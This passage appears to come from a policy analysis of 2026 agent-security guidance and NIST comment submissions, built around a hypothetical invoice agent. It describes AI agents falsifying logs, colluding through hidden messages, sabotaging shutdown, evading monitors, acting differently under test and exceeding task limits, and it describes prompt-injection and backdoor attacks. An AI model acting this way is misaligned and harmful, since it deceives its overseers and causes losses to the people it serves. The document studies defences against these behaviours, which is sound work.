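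The guidance's closest recommendation for detecting agents that behave differently under evaluation is to vary test conditions, including timing and whether other agents are present, to understand how they affect task performance. A tester could use the same method to look for an agent that behaves better when conditions suggest a test. ASD's ACSC and its partners report no results from using the method this way, and they describe reliable validation of agent security with current methods as "nearly impossible".

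The guidance focuses more on attackers when it covers threat modelling and incident response. It recommends taxonomies such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, and ATLAS is built around attackers' techniques. It also recommends procedures to detect, contain and recover from "agent compromise", a term that doesn't cover a misaligned agent that no one has compromised.

The agencies' most general advice may be their most useful on misalignment. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods and standards mature. A company that followed this advice would not let an agent pay suppliers unsupervised, so none of the four versions of the $40,000 loss could easily happen. But many organisations seem unlikely to follow it. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure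 and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities".

### The definition of a control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. That summer, several developers' models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. The guidance calls ordinary AI agents "SI agents" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as NIST explains in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

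The ten practices are voluntary and fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly |

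They apply to control incidents, which the agencies define as events in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The relevant controls are those, explicit or implicit, that define the scope of the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

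The scheming invoice agent fits this definition well. No one told it to write a false log entry, and the log exists so that people can oversee the agent. The openly misaligned version is more debatable. The company had told the agent to leave no invoice overdue and had not technically prevented it from paying after a failed account check. But the check would be pointless if the agent could ignore the result, so the company presumably had an implicit policy against doing so. Whether cases like this fit the definition will depend on someone's judgment about what the operator would have wanted.

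Investigators can apply the definition without knowing what the model was trying to do. The Replit deletion would probably qualify, because the agent deleted a database during a code freeze and no one had asked it to. That would be true whether the agent had misaligned aims or had lost track of the freeze. But a control incident could be a mistake, open misalignment or scheming, so a developer can't tell from the label what to repair.

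The threshold for a control incident is also lower than the threshold for loss of control in some earlier work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A control incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The lower threshold should make it possible to learn from small failures during testing, which are presumably much more common than catastrophic ones.

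### Why the definition excludes prompt injection and backdoors

A footnote excludes actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model. NIST, NSA and CISA count these as instructed actions, and therefore do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The instruction came from an attacker instead of the operator, but the agent still acted as someone intended. CAISI made the same distinction in January when it separated uncompromised models from adversarial attacks and planted backdoors.

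The exclusion makes practical sense. Companies already have procedures for responding to an intrusion, which usually involve finding and closing the intruder's way in. They can adapt these procedures to a hijacked agent. But if a misaligned model acted without an intruder, there is no way in to find, and blocking the route the model used may not help because the model could look for another.

The words "primary cause" leave unclear how to classify some incidents to which both an attacker and the agent contribute. Suppose a thief uses hidden text to tell the invoice agent to pay a new account. The agent finds that the payment is above its limit, so it raises the limit with an administrator's password it found in an old email. The thief asked for the payment, but no one told the agent to use the password. It's not clear from the footnote whether this would count as a control incident.

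Establishing that nobody instructed the agent to act may also take a long time, as with Cisco's category for agents with no "identifiable" external instruction. This matters little in the first few hours, because the agent has to be stopped either way. It matters more for later counts of control incidents, which may include attacks that investigators failed to trace.

Another footnote compares control incidents with cybersecurity incidents. NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that, without lawful authority, jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, as well as violations of law or security policy. The agencies say the difference is that a control incident comes from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system or information.

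An event can be both a security incident and a control incident, for example if an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent can also cause a control incident by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making a financial transaction without authorisation. The misaligned invoice payment could therefore be a control incident even though no one broke into anything. The two categories may overlap more than the contrast between source and target implies, because many unauthorised actions would also violate a security policy. Still, a response team trained to look for breaches could easily treat the payment as an accounting matter.

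### Precautions against the model itself

The agencies recommend many familiar technical practices, such as least privilege and restricted network access, but they treat the agent itself as a possible adversary, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does with its reference monitor. They tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also want developers to limit unauthorised coordination between agents and to watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

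The definition does not distinguish an agent that hides its aims from one that openly exceeds its instructions. But restricting unmonitored activity and securing the monitors would be relevant to both. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), an article in the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that the agencies also caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain a model under test. They want independent external auditors to assess the controls, and company executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

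The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that this applies especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents.

### NIST's workshop report and unfinished agent controls

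NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as an internal report, IR 8621. In its announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST describes the scope as cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Unintended actions include the actions of an openly misaligned agent, but the announcement does not mention concealment.

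At the workshop, NIST presented slides titled *AI Incident Management*. It plans to cover attacks on AI in updated cybersecurity guidance, and misuse and malfunction in new recommendations focused on harm, particularly to national security and public safety. Harm caused by an uncompromised model would seem to belong in the new recommendations, though a wrong payment of $40,000 would probably not be serious enough to be their focus.

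Some of the speakers' categories don't easily fit a model with its own aims. In an abstract that NIST published for the event, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services considered how incident response must change when "the asset under attack" is a model or agent. McGregor, another speaker, sorted incidents into unintentional harms, security incidents in which the AI system is the target, and misuse. Scheming would have to count as an unintentional harm, since no person intended it, but people who investigate accidents don't usually expect the machine to have falsified the evidence.

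NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular uses. The proposed overlays include one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. As of 20 October 2026, the only use-specific draft on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, so there was no agent overlay to grade. The overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That focus could cover misaligned models, which CAISI's January notice described as a threat to those properties, but it doesn't guarantee that the overlays will include them.

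NIST has continued its work on attacks separately, and on 9 November it released a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, this time focused on agents. The taxonomy is organised around the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. That is a reasonable way to catalogue attacks, but a company that used it as a complete list of what can go wrong with an agent would miss the incidents that NIST helped define a month earlier.

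### What this leaves for a business that buys an agent

The company with the invoice agent did not train the model, probably can't inspect its weights and may not see its full reasoning. The October document is addressed to such a company only indirectly, if at all, but some of the practices would transfer easily. The company could limit the agent's access, write down the scope of its task, prepare a way to stop it and rehearse what to do if it misbehaves. It could do little about copied model weights or how the developer tests models before release.

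The Five Eyes guide is more directly useful because its sections on deploying and operating agents are for vendors and operators, and those sections include most of the monitoring that could expose a deceptive agent. However, a customer may not have the access needed to monitor an agent's "internal reasoning", as the guide advises. Testing for specification gaming is in a section mainly for developers and vendors, though operators "may want to reference" it when choosing a product. In practice, the company would have to ask the vendor what it had tested and largely trust the answer.

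Ordinary businesses can find plenty of guidance on attackers. On 30 November, CISA issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about criminals and other hostile actors who use agents to speed up intrusions. It advises organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet, install patches promptly and use stronger authentication. The alert does not cover the agents that an organisation itself deploys.

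Agencies seem to know that deployers need more guidance. In March 2026, NIST reported finding repeated calls, both in its workshops and in the literature it reviewed, for further guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST's announcement of IR 8621 also lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. Until someone settles this, a company and its vendor could each assume that the other is watching for misalignment.

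People harmed by someone else's agent are in an even weaker position. Parnes (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection is partly fair. The practices include a channel for reports from affected third parties and coordination with them, but the organisation that runs the agent is responsible for both. A victim still depends on that organisation to notice the incident or take a report seriously.

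### Grades, and what voluntary guidance shows

| Document | Outside attack | Backdoored model | Open misalignment | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guide, May 2026 | Defended | Named, mainly as data poisoning and model manipulation | Defended | Defended |
| Key practices, October 2026 | Named, in order to exclude it | Named, in order to exclude it | Defended | Defended, under the same definition |
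| NIST's announcement of IR 8621, November 2026 | Named | Not named | Named | Not named |

None of these is rated "tested", which is unsurprising for advisory documents. The entries for the October practices understate what those practices could do, because limiting an agent's access would help against a hijacked agent, even though the definition excludes hijacked agents.

The guidance shows that security agencies in five countries consider misaligned and deceptive agents a normal subject for security advice, so a vendor can no longer easily claim that the threat is too speculative to plan for. A buyer can also use the definition of a control incident to ask a vendor, for example, whether its product would detect an uninstructed action by an agent that no one had attacked.

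The guidance doesn't show that companies follow its advice. Agencies may recommend a measure because good companies already use it, or because hardly any companies do. There is some evidence for the second explanation here. Johnson reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, the test environments involved in the summer's incidents lacked both the technical controls and the outside monitoring that the October document recommends. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, told Congress that leading developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test.

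There is less evidence about ordinary businesses. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have tested plans for ransomware and data theft, but not many have updated them for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh is a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who advises companies on data and cyber matters, but gives no survey figures, so this is an informed impression. Audits, or contracts that require particular controls, would be better evidence, because a company can endorse voluntary guidance without changing how it runs its agents.

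## What companies told the US government about uncompromised models

In its January request for information, NIST named uncompromised models as a threat and invited anyone to comment. The replies therefore work as a rough survey of which threats companies think are worth defending against. They are better evidence of this than voluntary guidance, which shows what agencies want companies to do.

### The questions

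NIST asked 24 questions in five groups: threats to agents, security practices, assessment methods, limits on where agents operate, and wider matters such as research and the role of government. It suggested that respondents with little time prioritise nine of the questions. The deadline for responses was 9 March 2026.

The notice mentions misalignment and uncompromised models only in its background section, not in its questions. The only attack the questions name is prompt injection, so a company could answer every question in good faith without discussing a misaligned model. But one of the priority questions was about threats unique to agents, which gave respondents an obvious place to raise the subject. A reply that discusses misaligned models at length is fairly good evidence that the company took the threat seriously, but silence is weak evidence that it dismissed the threat.

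### How many replied

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the docket (the public file of submissions) listed comments from more than 930 organisations and individuals. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest from the Technology Policy Institute, refers to "over 80 substantive comments". The second figure is smaller because it includes only the comments the institute considered substantive.

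The digest doesn't explain how the institute decided which comments were substantive. It links to just over 70 filings but leaves out those from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Both wrote about misaligned models in some detail, so the digest probably understates how much the docket says on the subject.

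NIST published its own summary in May. In the abstract, Riggs and colleagues report that commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The abstract doesn't give the number of replies. It also doesn't mention uncompromised models, which suggests that misalignment was not among the main findings, though this is little evidence of what individual commenters thought.

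### Security vendors and trade groups

Many security vendors replied, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta, Cisco and Lasso Security. Wallsten and Oh Lam call indirect prompt injection the "consensus #1 threat" across the filings. None of their ten main takeaways is about a model with aims of its own. The closest is a remark that Anthropic and Microsoft both found existing definitions of a security incident unsuitable for cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

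Some of the vendors' recommendations would help anyway. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, CrowdStrike and the software company Elastic want at least one enforcement layer that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. This kind of control would stop the invoice agent's $40,000 payment whatever the cause.

How well other proposals work depends more on why an agent misbehaves. Okta wants each agent to have its own digital identity, but a misaligned invoice agent could log in under its own name and still pay the wrong account. Elastic proposes learning an agent's normal behaviour, isolating agents that depart from it and reversing what they did. That could catch an agent that changes after an attack, but one that was misaligned from the start might look normal, because its bad payments would be part of the baseline.

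The digest gives most vendors only a phrase or two, which shows what they emphasised but not what they omitted. For example, the telecoms company Ericsson calls agents "new insiders", which could mean hijacked agents, misaligned ones or both.

BSA, which represents software companies, described four distinctive risks of agents, according to Cybersecurity Dive: they act in the real world, switch between tools, retain information that hackers could poison, and behave too unpredictably for fixed rules to work. Of these, only poisoning clearly requires an attacker. BSA's recommendations, such as cataloguing an agent's permissions and monitoring it in real time, could also help with an uncompromised agent. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned against "overly rigid or premature mandates" and asked for room to experiment.

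The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition wrote about how companies use agents in security work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Computing Research Association and a partner body raised the issues of delegating credentials to agents, accountability for failures, and failures spreading between agents, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. These accounts are too brief to be a basis for grading any of the four groups' replies.

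### Six replies compared

Six other replies address the question more closely, though none is from a company that mainly sells security products. They come from the AI developer Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, the OpenID Foundation (which maintains standards for logging in to online services), Princeton University, CNAS and the Future of Life Institute. All six organisations recognise that agents can behave unpredictably without an attacker, so the table grades their replies only on misaligned models, whether openly misaligned or scheming.

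| Reply | Misaligned models | Mentions deception or concealment | Main defence that would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested, without figures | Briefly | Limits on tools and environment |
| CNAS | Tested, in cited research | Yes | Reading the model's reasoning; human checkpoints |
| Future of Life Institute | Tested, in cited research | Yes | Fixed controls outside the model |
| OpenID Foundation | Defended | Yes | Separate identities and short-lived access |
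| Princeton University | Named | No | Reliability tests before deployment |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not named | No | None specific to misalignment |
| **Count** | **5 named, of which 4 defended, of which 3 tested** | **4 of 6** | |

Three replies are graded "tested", which is generous. All three cite research on AI systems monitoring other AI systems, and none of the results is very reassuring. Anthropic (2026) cites its evaluations of sabotage by models, including SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that also tests the monitors meant to catch sabotage, and reports "meaningful but incomplete coverage". The Future of Life Institute's submission, *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), cites research by the institute's president and colleagues at MIT, who found that such oversight breaks down when the monitored model is more capable than the monitor.

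*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, CNAS's reply (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), cites a study by Motwani and others on secret collusion. The models in that study could exchange hidden messages in ordinary-looking text while equally capable systems watched them, and more powerful models were better at it. The study shows that models can collude secretly, but it doesn't show that they would do so in ordinary use.

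Five-sixths of this small sample named misaligned models, but that share does not necessarily hold for the whole docket. Half of the sample comes from research and advocacy bodies, which are more likely than most companies to raise the subject. The docket is not a random sample of the industry either, because respondents chose whether to submit.

Companies also had commercial reasons to emphasise some threats over others. NIST is not a regulator, but Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that its voluntary standards can end up in federal procurement rules, insurance criteria and negligence cases. They add that several companies promoted their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for a standard. A vendor that sells identity software has good reason to tell NIST that identity is the main problem, even if it privately worries about misalignment.

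### The Frontier Model Forum's omission

The Frontier Model Forum's (2026) reply leaves out misalignment, which is striking because the Forum's members build the most advanced models. Its first concern is "Rogue Action", which it defines as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour. That definition could include misalignment, but the only cause the Forum discusses under that heading is prompt injection, which it calls a core driver. The other three concerns are data disclosure, attacks on training (including backdoors) and unsafe configuration.

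Anthropic is a member of the Forum, and its reply, dated the same day, describes harm by uncompromised agents as "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions. The Forum's silence on misalignment doesn't show that its members were unaware of it, because an industry body may include only what all its members are comfortable saying, and the Forum's reply is only a few pages long. The Forum's June brief did mention misaligned actions, though mostly in reference to hijacked agents.

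### Anthropic's criticism of NIST's frameworks

Anthropic gives the fullest argument that existing security frameworks leave out uncompromised models. It says that NIST's frameworks for securing AI consider outside adversaries and people who deliberately misuse a system, and that this threat model "does not include the agent itself".

Its examples involve agents that stay within their permissions. One agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. A third is told to delete all emails from the last month "and" all emails from a certain person. It deletes both sets, but the user meant only the emails from that person in the last month.

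Anthropic then goes through NIST's publications:

- The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes failures that come from design flaws.
- The guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm to public safety.
- The guidance on secure development excludes deployment.
- The incident response guidance gives seven examples of incidents, and each one begins with "an attacker", much like the entries in OpenClaw's threat model.

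According to Anthropic, an April 2024 draft of NIST's profile for generative AI listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems as risks, but the final version in July left them out.

Anthropic argues that the official definition of a cybersecurity incident, which centres on events "without lawful authority", fails for similar reasons. In the calendar example, the user had granted the agent access, so the agent arguably had authority. In the salary example, the agent read only documents it was allowed to read.

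The argument is persuasive about what these documents emphasize but slightly overstated about the definition, which also covers violations of security policy. If a company's policy bars an agent from sending messages, the calendar trick could count as an incident. But companies rarely write policies that anticipate every workaround.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent deletes the wrong emails, which seems to be a misunderstanding. In another, an agent works around a ban on email, which is closer to open misalignment. None of the agents hides anything, so the examples are weak evidence that defences against scheming are needed.

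Anthropic asked NIST to develop shared terms for these failures. Seven months later, in October, NIST, NSA and CISA published something similar, a definition of a control incident. The definition depends on whether anyone instructed the agent to act, not on whether the agent had lawful authority. It would probably cover the calendar trick, if barring the agent from email implied a policy against sending messages by other means. Whether it covers the deleted emails is less clear, because the user did tell the agent to delete something. The summer's incidents may well have influenced the agencies more than the comments did.

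Anthropic distinguishes four layers of defence: the model, its tools, the software that runs it, and the environment it operates in. It argues that the outer layers do most to determine how much damage a failure causes. For example, an agent that makes payments doesn't need to be able to pay arbitrary recipients.

Some of Anthropic's other defences rely on the model's cooperation. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants, and reports that Claude does this on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. This training should reduce misunderstandings like the one that led to the deleted emails, but it would do little against a scheming model, which might know exactly what the user wanted.

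### Agents as insiders

Mallah describes a misaligned agent as a "synthetic insider threat". The agent has legitimate access, so defences at the edge of the network would not stop it. It can gradually collect data, credentials and influence through actions that are each permitted, and it has no colleagues who might notice odd behaviour. Mallah adds that an agent able to find its way around a complex organisation can also work out how the organisation monitors it, and stay below the threshold for an alert.

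It is plausible that an agent could carry out the last step, but that doesn't show that it would want to evade monitoring. Mallah cites behavioural evidence from Palisade Research, whose tests found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. These tests show that a model can resist shutdown without an attacker's help, but they are much weaker evidence for the threat Mallah describes, in which agents patiently accumulate access inside a company.

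Still, Mallah's recommendations are more specific than most. Mallah advises organisations to treat an agent's growing store of credentials and knowledge as a warning sign, even if the agent has broken no rule. Mallah also recommends that fixed controls outside the model come before AI monitors, because a control that does not reason cannot be deceived, and that testers observe agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions and check whether they behave differently when monitoring is present.

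Hayum and colleagues put more weight on the reasoning that agents write as they work, calling it a critical surface for detecting both misalignment and compromise. In the invoice example, that reasoning might reveal a false log entry before the payment went out. But this depends on the model writing down what it is really doing. Hayum and colleagues urge developers to preserve their ability to monitor reasoning. They also recommend human review at regular intervals and before irreversible actions, which would help even if the reasoning was misleading.

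The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) is closer to the security industry, as its authors come from a working group whose members include security vendors, banks and technology companies. It warns of "scheming", which it says can happen without any adversary. It recommends looking for scheming with pressure tests that check whether agents pursue the user's intentions or develop misaligned objectives, but doesn't explain how to run these tests.

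Most of the reply is about identity. Its main recommendation is that agents stop using people's passwords and access keys, because when an agent uses a person's credentials, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them acted. The group also wants access that expires within minutes. These measures would help investigators trace a misaligned agent's actions and would limit what it could do between tasks. They would not prevent a misaligned agent from misusing the access it needs for its current task, such as the invoice agent's authority to pay suppliers.

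### Princeton's argument about unreliable agents

Researchers at Princeton University expected most respondents to write about attacks and backdoors, and the institute's digest suggests they were right. The researchers themselves wrote about uncompromised models, but mainly about unreliable ones.

They argue that an agent often enforces a company's rules, so an inconsistent agent enforces them inconsistently. Their airline agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts. This matters for security because a customer who is refused can get the refund by asking again, without hacking anything or hiding an instruction. If each attempt is independent, a customer who asks up to three times has about a 94% chance of getting the refund (1 − 0.4³).

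The researchers measured reliability with twelve metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing each time
- robustness, or how well it copes with rephrased requests and technical faults
- predictability, or whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, or how often it breaks stated rules and how much harm results

Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, because they had more ways to approach a task. The researchers conclude that a company can't assume a more capable model is more secure. They suggest that agents working alone in critical infrastructure would probably need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. No agent came close to that when the researchers wrote in March 2026.

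One could object that this turns every quality problem into a security problem, even though an agent that returns a report in the wrong format doesn't threaten anyone's security. The researchers partly answer this by measuring the severity of failures separately from their frequency. They also point out that aviation and nuclear engineers treat internal failures as seriously as attacks, and that car makers have a standard for vehicles that behave unsafely even when every component works as designed. Anthropic makes a very similar point when it complains that security frameworks have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned.

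Princeton's reply extends the definition of uncompromised models beyond the examples in NIST's notice. The notice's wording allows this, as does NIST's announcement, which refers to actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

Princeton's tests could end up measuring something simpler than misalignment. If the invoice agent paid the old account in all five test runs, it would get a perfect score for consistency because it failed the same way each time. The safety metrics could catch the failure, but only if the testers had written a rule against paying after a failed account check and looked at the bank's records instead of the agent's log. A scheming agent that recognised the test could behave well in all five runs and score well on everything.

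Repeated runs would still help distinguish random errors from an unintended goal, and NIST could adopt Princeton's protocol for that purpose. But NIST would need other tests, such as the covert observation that Mallah recommends, to look for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that someone is checking.

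## Security designs that treat the model as untrusted

Several replies to NIST recommended fixed controls outside the model. If a control limits what an agent can do regardless of the agent's reasons, a company that built it to stop attackers is also protected against a misaligned model, even if nobody there thought about misalignment. This suggests a good defence of the security industry, because its threat lists could then leave out the misaligned model without much harm.

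Controls that restrict an agent's actions often work whether outside text has manipulated the model or the model itself is misaligned. But a misaligned model can do harm without reading any outside text, so controls that restrict only the influence of that text usually don't stop it.

### The case for distrusting the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the most detailed case for treating the model as untrusted. Many developers have tried to protect agents by training models to resist hostile text. The paper argues that this can't be enough, because attackers have kept defeating such training, first in image classifiers and now in language models. Operating systems instead confine programs and check each request a program makes, because their designers can't make every program trustworthy.

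The paper lists five principles for doing the same with agents. Two are least privilege and complete mediation, which means that no request can bypass the reference monitor. The other three are:

- **Tamper resistance:** nothing outside the trusted computing base can alter the monitor or its policy.
- **Secure information flow:** secrets don't reach places they shouldn't, even when each separate request is allowed.
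- **Allowance for human error:** people approve things they don't understand and write policies that are too loose.

None of the five depends on why the agent misbehaves, which is the main reason to expect them to work against misalignment.

The paper rejects using a second AI model as the monitor. Such a monitor gives no firm guarantee, and it often has the same weaknesses as the agent it watches, so text that fools one will probably fool the other. Misalignment raises a similar worry, because two models with similar training could develop similar unwanted aims.

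The paper's stated scope seems to have changed. One version excluded scheming and other deception as a matter for AI safety research, "where the model is misaligned and there is no external attacker". The version that neither assumes nor excludes misalignment appears to be later, and cites one of the summer's incidents. The reference monitor proposed in the narrower version works the same way under either scope, so it was already useful against the misalignment that version excluded.

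Other papers include misalignment from the start. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) argues that an agent must not be able to reach its own controls, whether it is hijacked, misaligned or wrong. It calls prompt injection "the most visible version of this threat and the least of it". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker gains nothing from a hijacked model if the layer that carries out its actions blocks them "regardless of intent".

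By contrast, *Kairos* (2026) considers only an attacker who controls what the agent reads but can't tamper directly with the agent or its model. It proposes a monitor that holds back the agent's effects on the outside world until a policy authorises them. The monitor might well stop a misaligned model too, but a buyer couldn't tell that from the threat model.

### Agents compared with operating systems

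*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) likens the model to a user of a computer, its tools to the system calls through which programs request services, and the agent's runtime (the software that runs the loop) to the operating system's kernel. A kernel has to enforce its rules whatever a user does, so the paper treats the model as completely untrusted and aims for security that holds even if someone has compromised the model.

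Pirch and colleagues still define the attacker as an outsider, who sends the agent messages or plants a malicious file, website or skill (an add-on that extends what an agent can do). The attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the computer the agent runs on. They distrust the model because an outsider can deceive it, much as a phishing email deceives an employee.

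They tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
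| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very little code | 7 | 8 | 1 |

These tests are fairly informative about misaligned models, because they mostly measured whether the runtime stops a harmful action, not whether the model refuses to attempt it. The model was usually cooperative. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw attacks with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some needed a reworded prompt. A runtime that lets a tricked model take a harmful action will presumably also let a misaligned model take it.

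Two results are especially relevant to scheming. All four agents sent messages to people they should not have contacted, and in three of them an attacker could tamper with the log files. The Five Eyes agencies recommend checking an agent's reports against system logs, but this check is of little use if the agent can edit the logs.

The failed attacks are less informative because Pirch and colleagues tested the most direct attacks and left out chains of several steps. An outsider has to plan such a chain in advance or steer the agent through it, but a capable misaligned model could look for one itself while it works.

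### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is one of the most developed attempts to build an agent around an untrusted model. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it improves on Willison's earlier design.

That earlier design used two models: a planner that took the user's request and could use tools, and a reader that handled untrusted documents and had no tools. The planner never saw the documents, so it couldn't follow instructions hidden in them. But it used values that the reader extracted. If a user asked the agent to send a file to Bob and Bob's address was in some meeting notes, an attacker who could edit the notes could make the reader return a different address.

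CaMeL adds a third part, an interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model. Suppose a user tells the invoice agent to pay the latest supplier invoice. The planner would write a short program, something like this:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
account = ask_reader("Find the bank account number", invoice)
amount = ask_reader("Find the amount due", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

The agent then carries out the request as follows:

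1. The interpreter runs the program line by line. It calls the tools, so the planner never does so directly.
2. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the invoice to the reader, which returns a value.
3. The interpreter labels the value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from the value inherits the label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It can then allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

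In the outside attack from the first section, the hidden text in the PDF would reach only the reader. The reader might return the thief's account number, but the text couldn't add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) says that under CaMeL, an injection can only "alter the value bound to a variable". The label would show that the number came from an emailed document, and a policy could require confirmation before any payment to such an account.

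CaMeL's designers tested it against prompt injection and report that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark for that attack. They don't claim to have solved prompt injection completely. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start to approve everything.

### If the planner is misaligned

CaMeL treats the model that reads untrusted data as hostile, so it makes little difference whether an attacker has deceived that model or the model has unwanted aims. In both cases the model can return a false value but can't call a tool.

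The planner is the trusted model in CaMeL. According to Dehghantanha, CaMeL assumes a trusted request and correctly specified policies. It also relies on the planner to write a program that faithfully carries out the request. The design protects the planner from attackers by keeping untrusted text away from it, but does not address any aims the planner acquired in training.

Even so, CaMeL would restrict a misaligned planner in some ways. In the openly misaligned version of the invoice example, the agent pays an account number from a two-year-old email. The planner could write a program that searches old emails whenever the account check fails. But CaMeL would label the number as coming from an email, and a policy against paying such numbers would block the payment.

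CaMeL might also prevent the loss in the backdoor version. The trigger is a reference code on the invoice, which the planner never sees. The reader model would see the code and might return the accomplice's account number, but the number would again have a label attached.

The labels are much less useful for anything the planner writes into the program. In the scheming version, the planner could include a line that logs "account check succeeded" whatever the result. A policy that checks for untrusted sources would not block this message, because the text comes from the planner rather than a document. Nor would it block an account number that the planner had memorised in training. The rule that refuses unconfirmed accounts would still stop the money from being sent, because it applies no matter who supplied the number.

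A company that uses CaMeL against prompt injection also gets some protection from a misaligned planner, but how much depends on the policies it writes. If it thinks only about attackers, it will tend to write policies about where data came from. To restrain the planner, it also needs policies that limit what the agent may do with data from any source.

Later work on CaMeL could strengthen or weaken its restraint on the planner. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify a plan before it runs, which could catch a harmful program if someone has written a rule that the program breaks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It leaves out security policies because they may be wrong, and instead restricts how the program can call the reader and adds redundant checks inside it. This is a reasonable response to hostile text on a screen, but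 leaving out the policies removes the part of CaMeL that most restrains the planner.

### The lethal trifecta

For the many companies that won't redesign their agents around an interpreter, Willison (2025) offers a simpler rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

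The rule assumes an outside thief. Against a misaligned model, it matters which capability the company withholds.

| Capability withheld | Outside thief | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Has nothing to steal | Has nothing private to leak |
| Untrusted content | Can't plant instructions | Can still leak data |
| External communication | Can't receive the data | Can't send data out, but can still damage it |

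A company could follow the rule fully by keeping untrusted content from the agent and still get no protection from misalignment. For example, staff might type in each invoice so that the agent never reads a stranger's document. The agent could still send supplier records to an outside address if it had a reason to.

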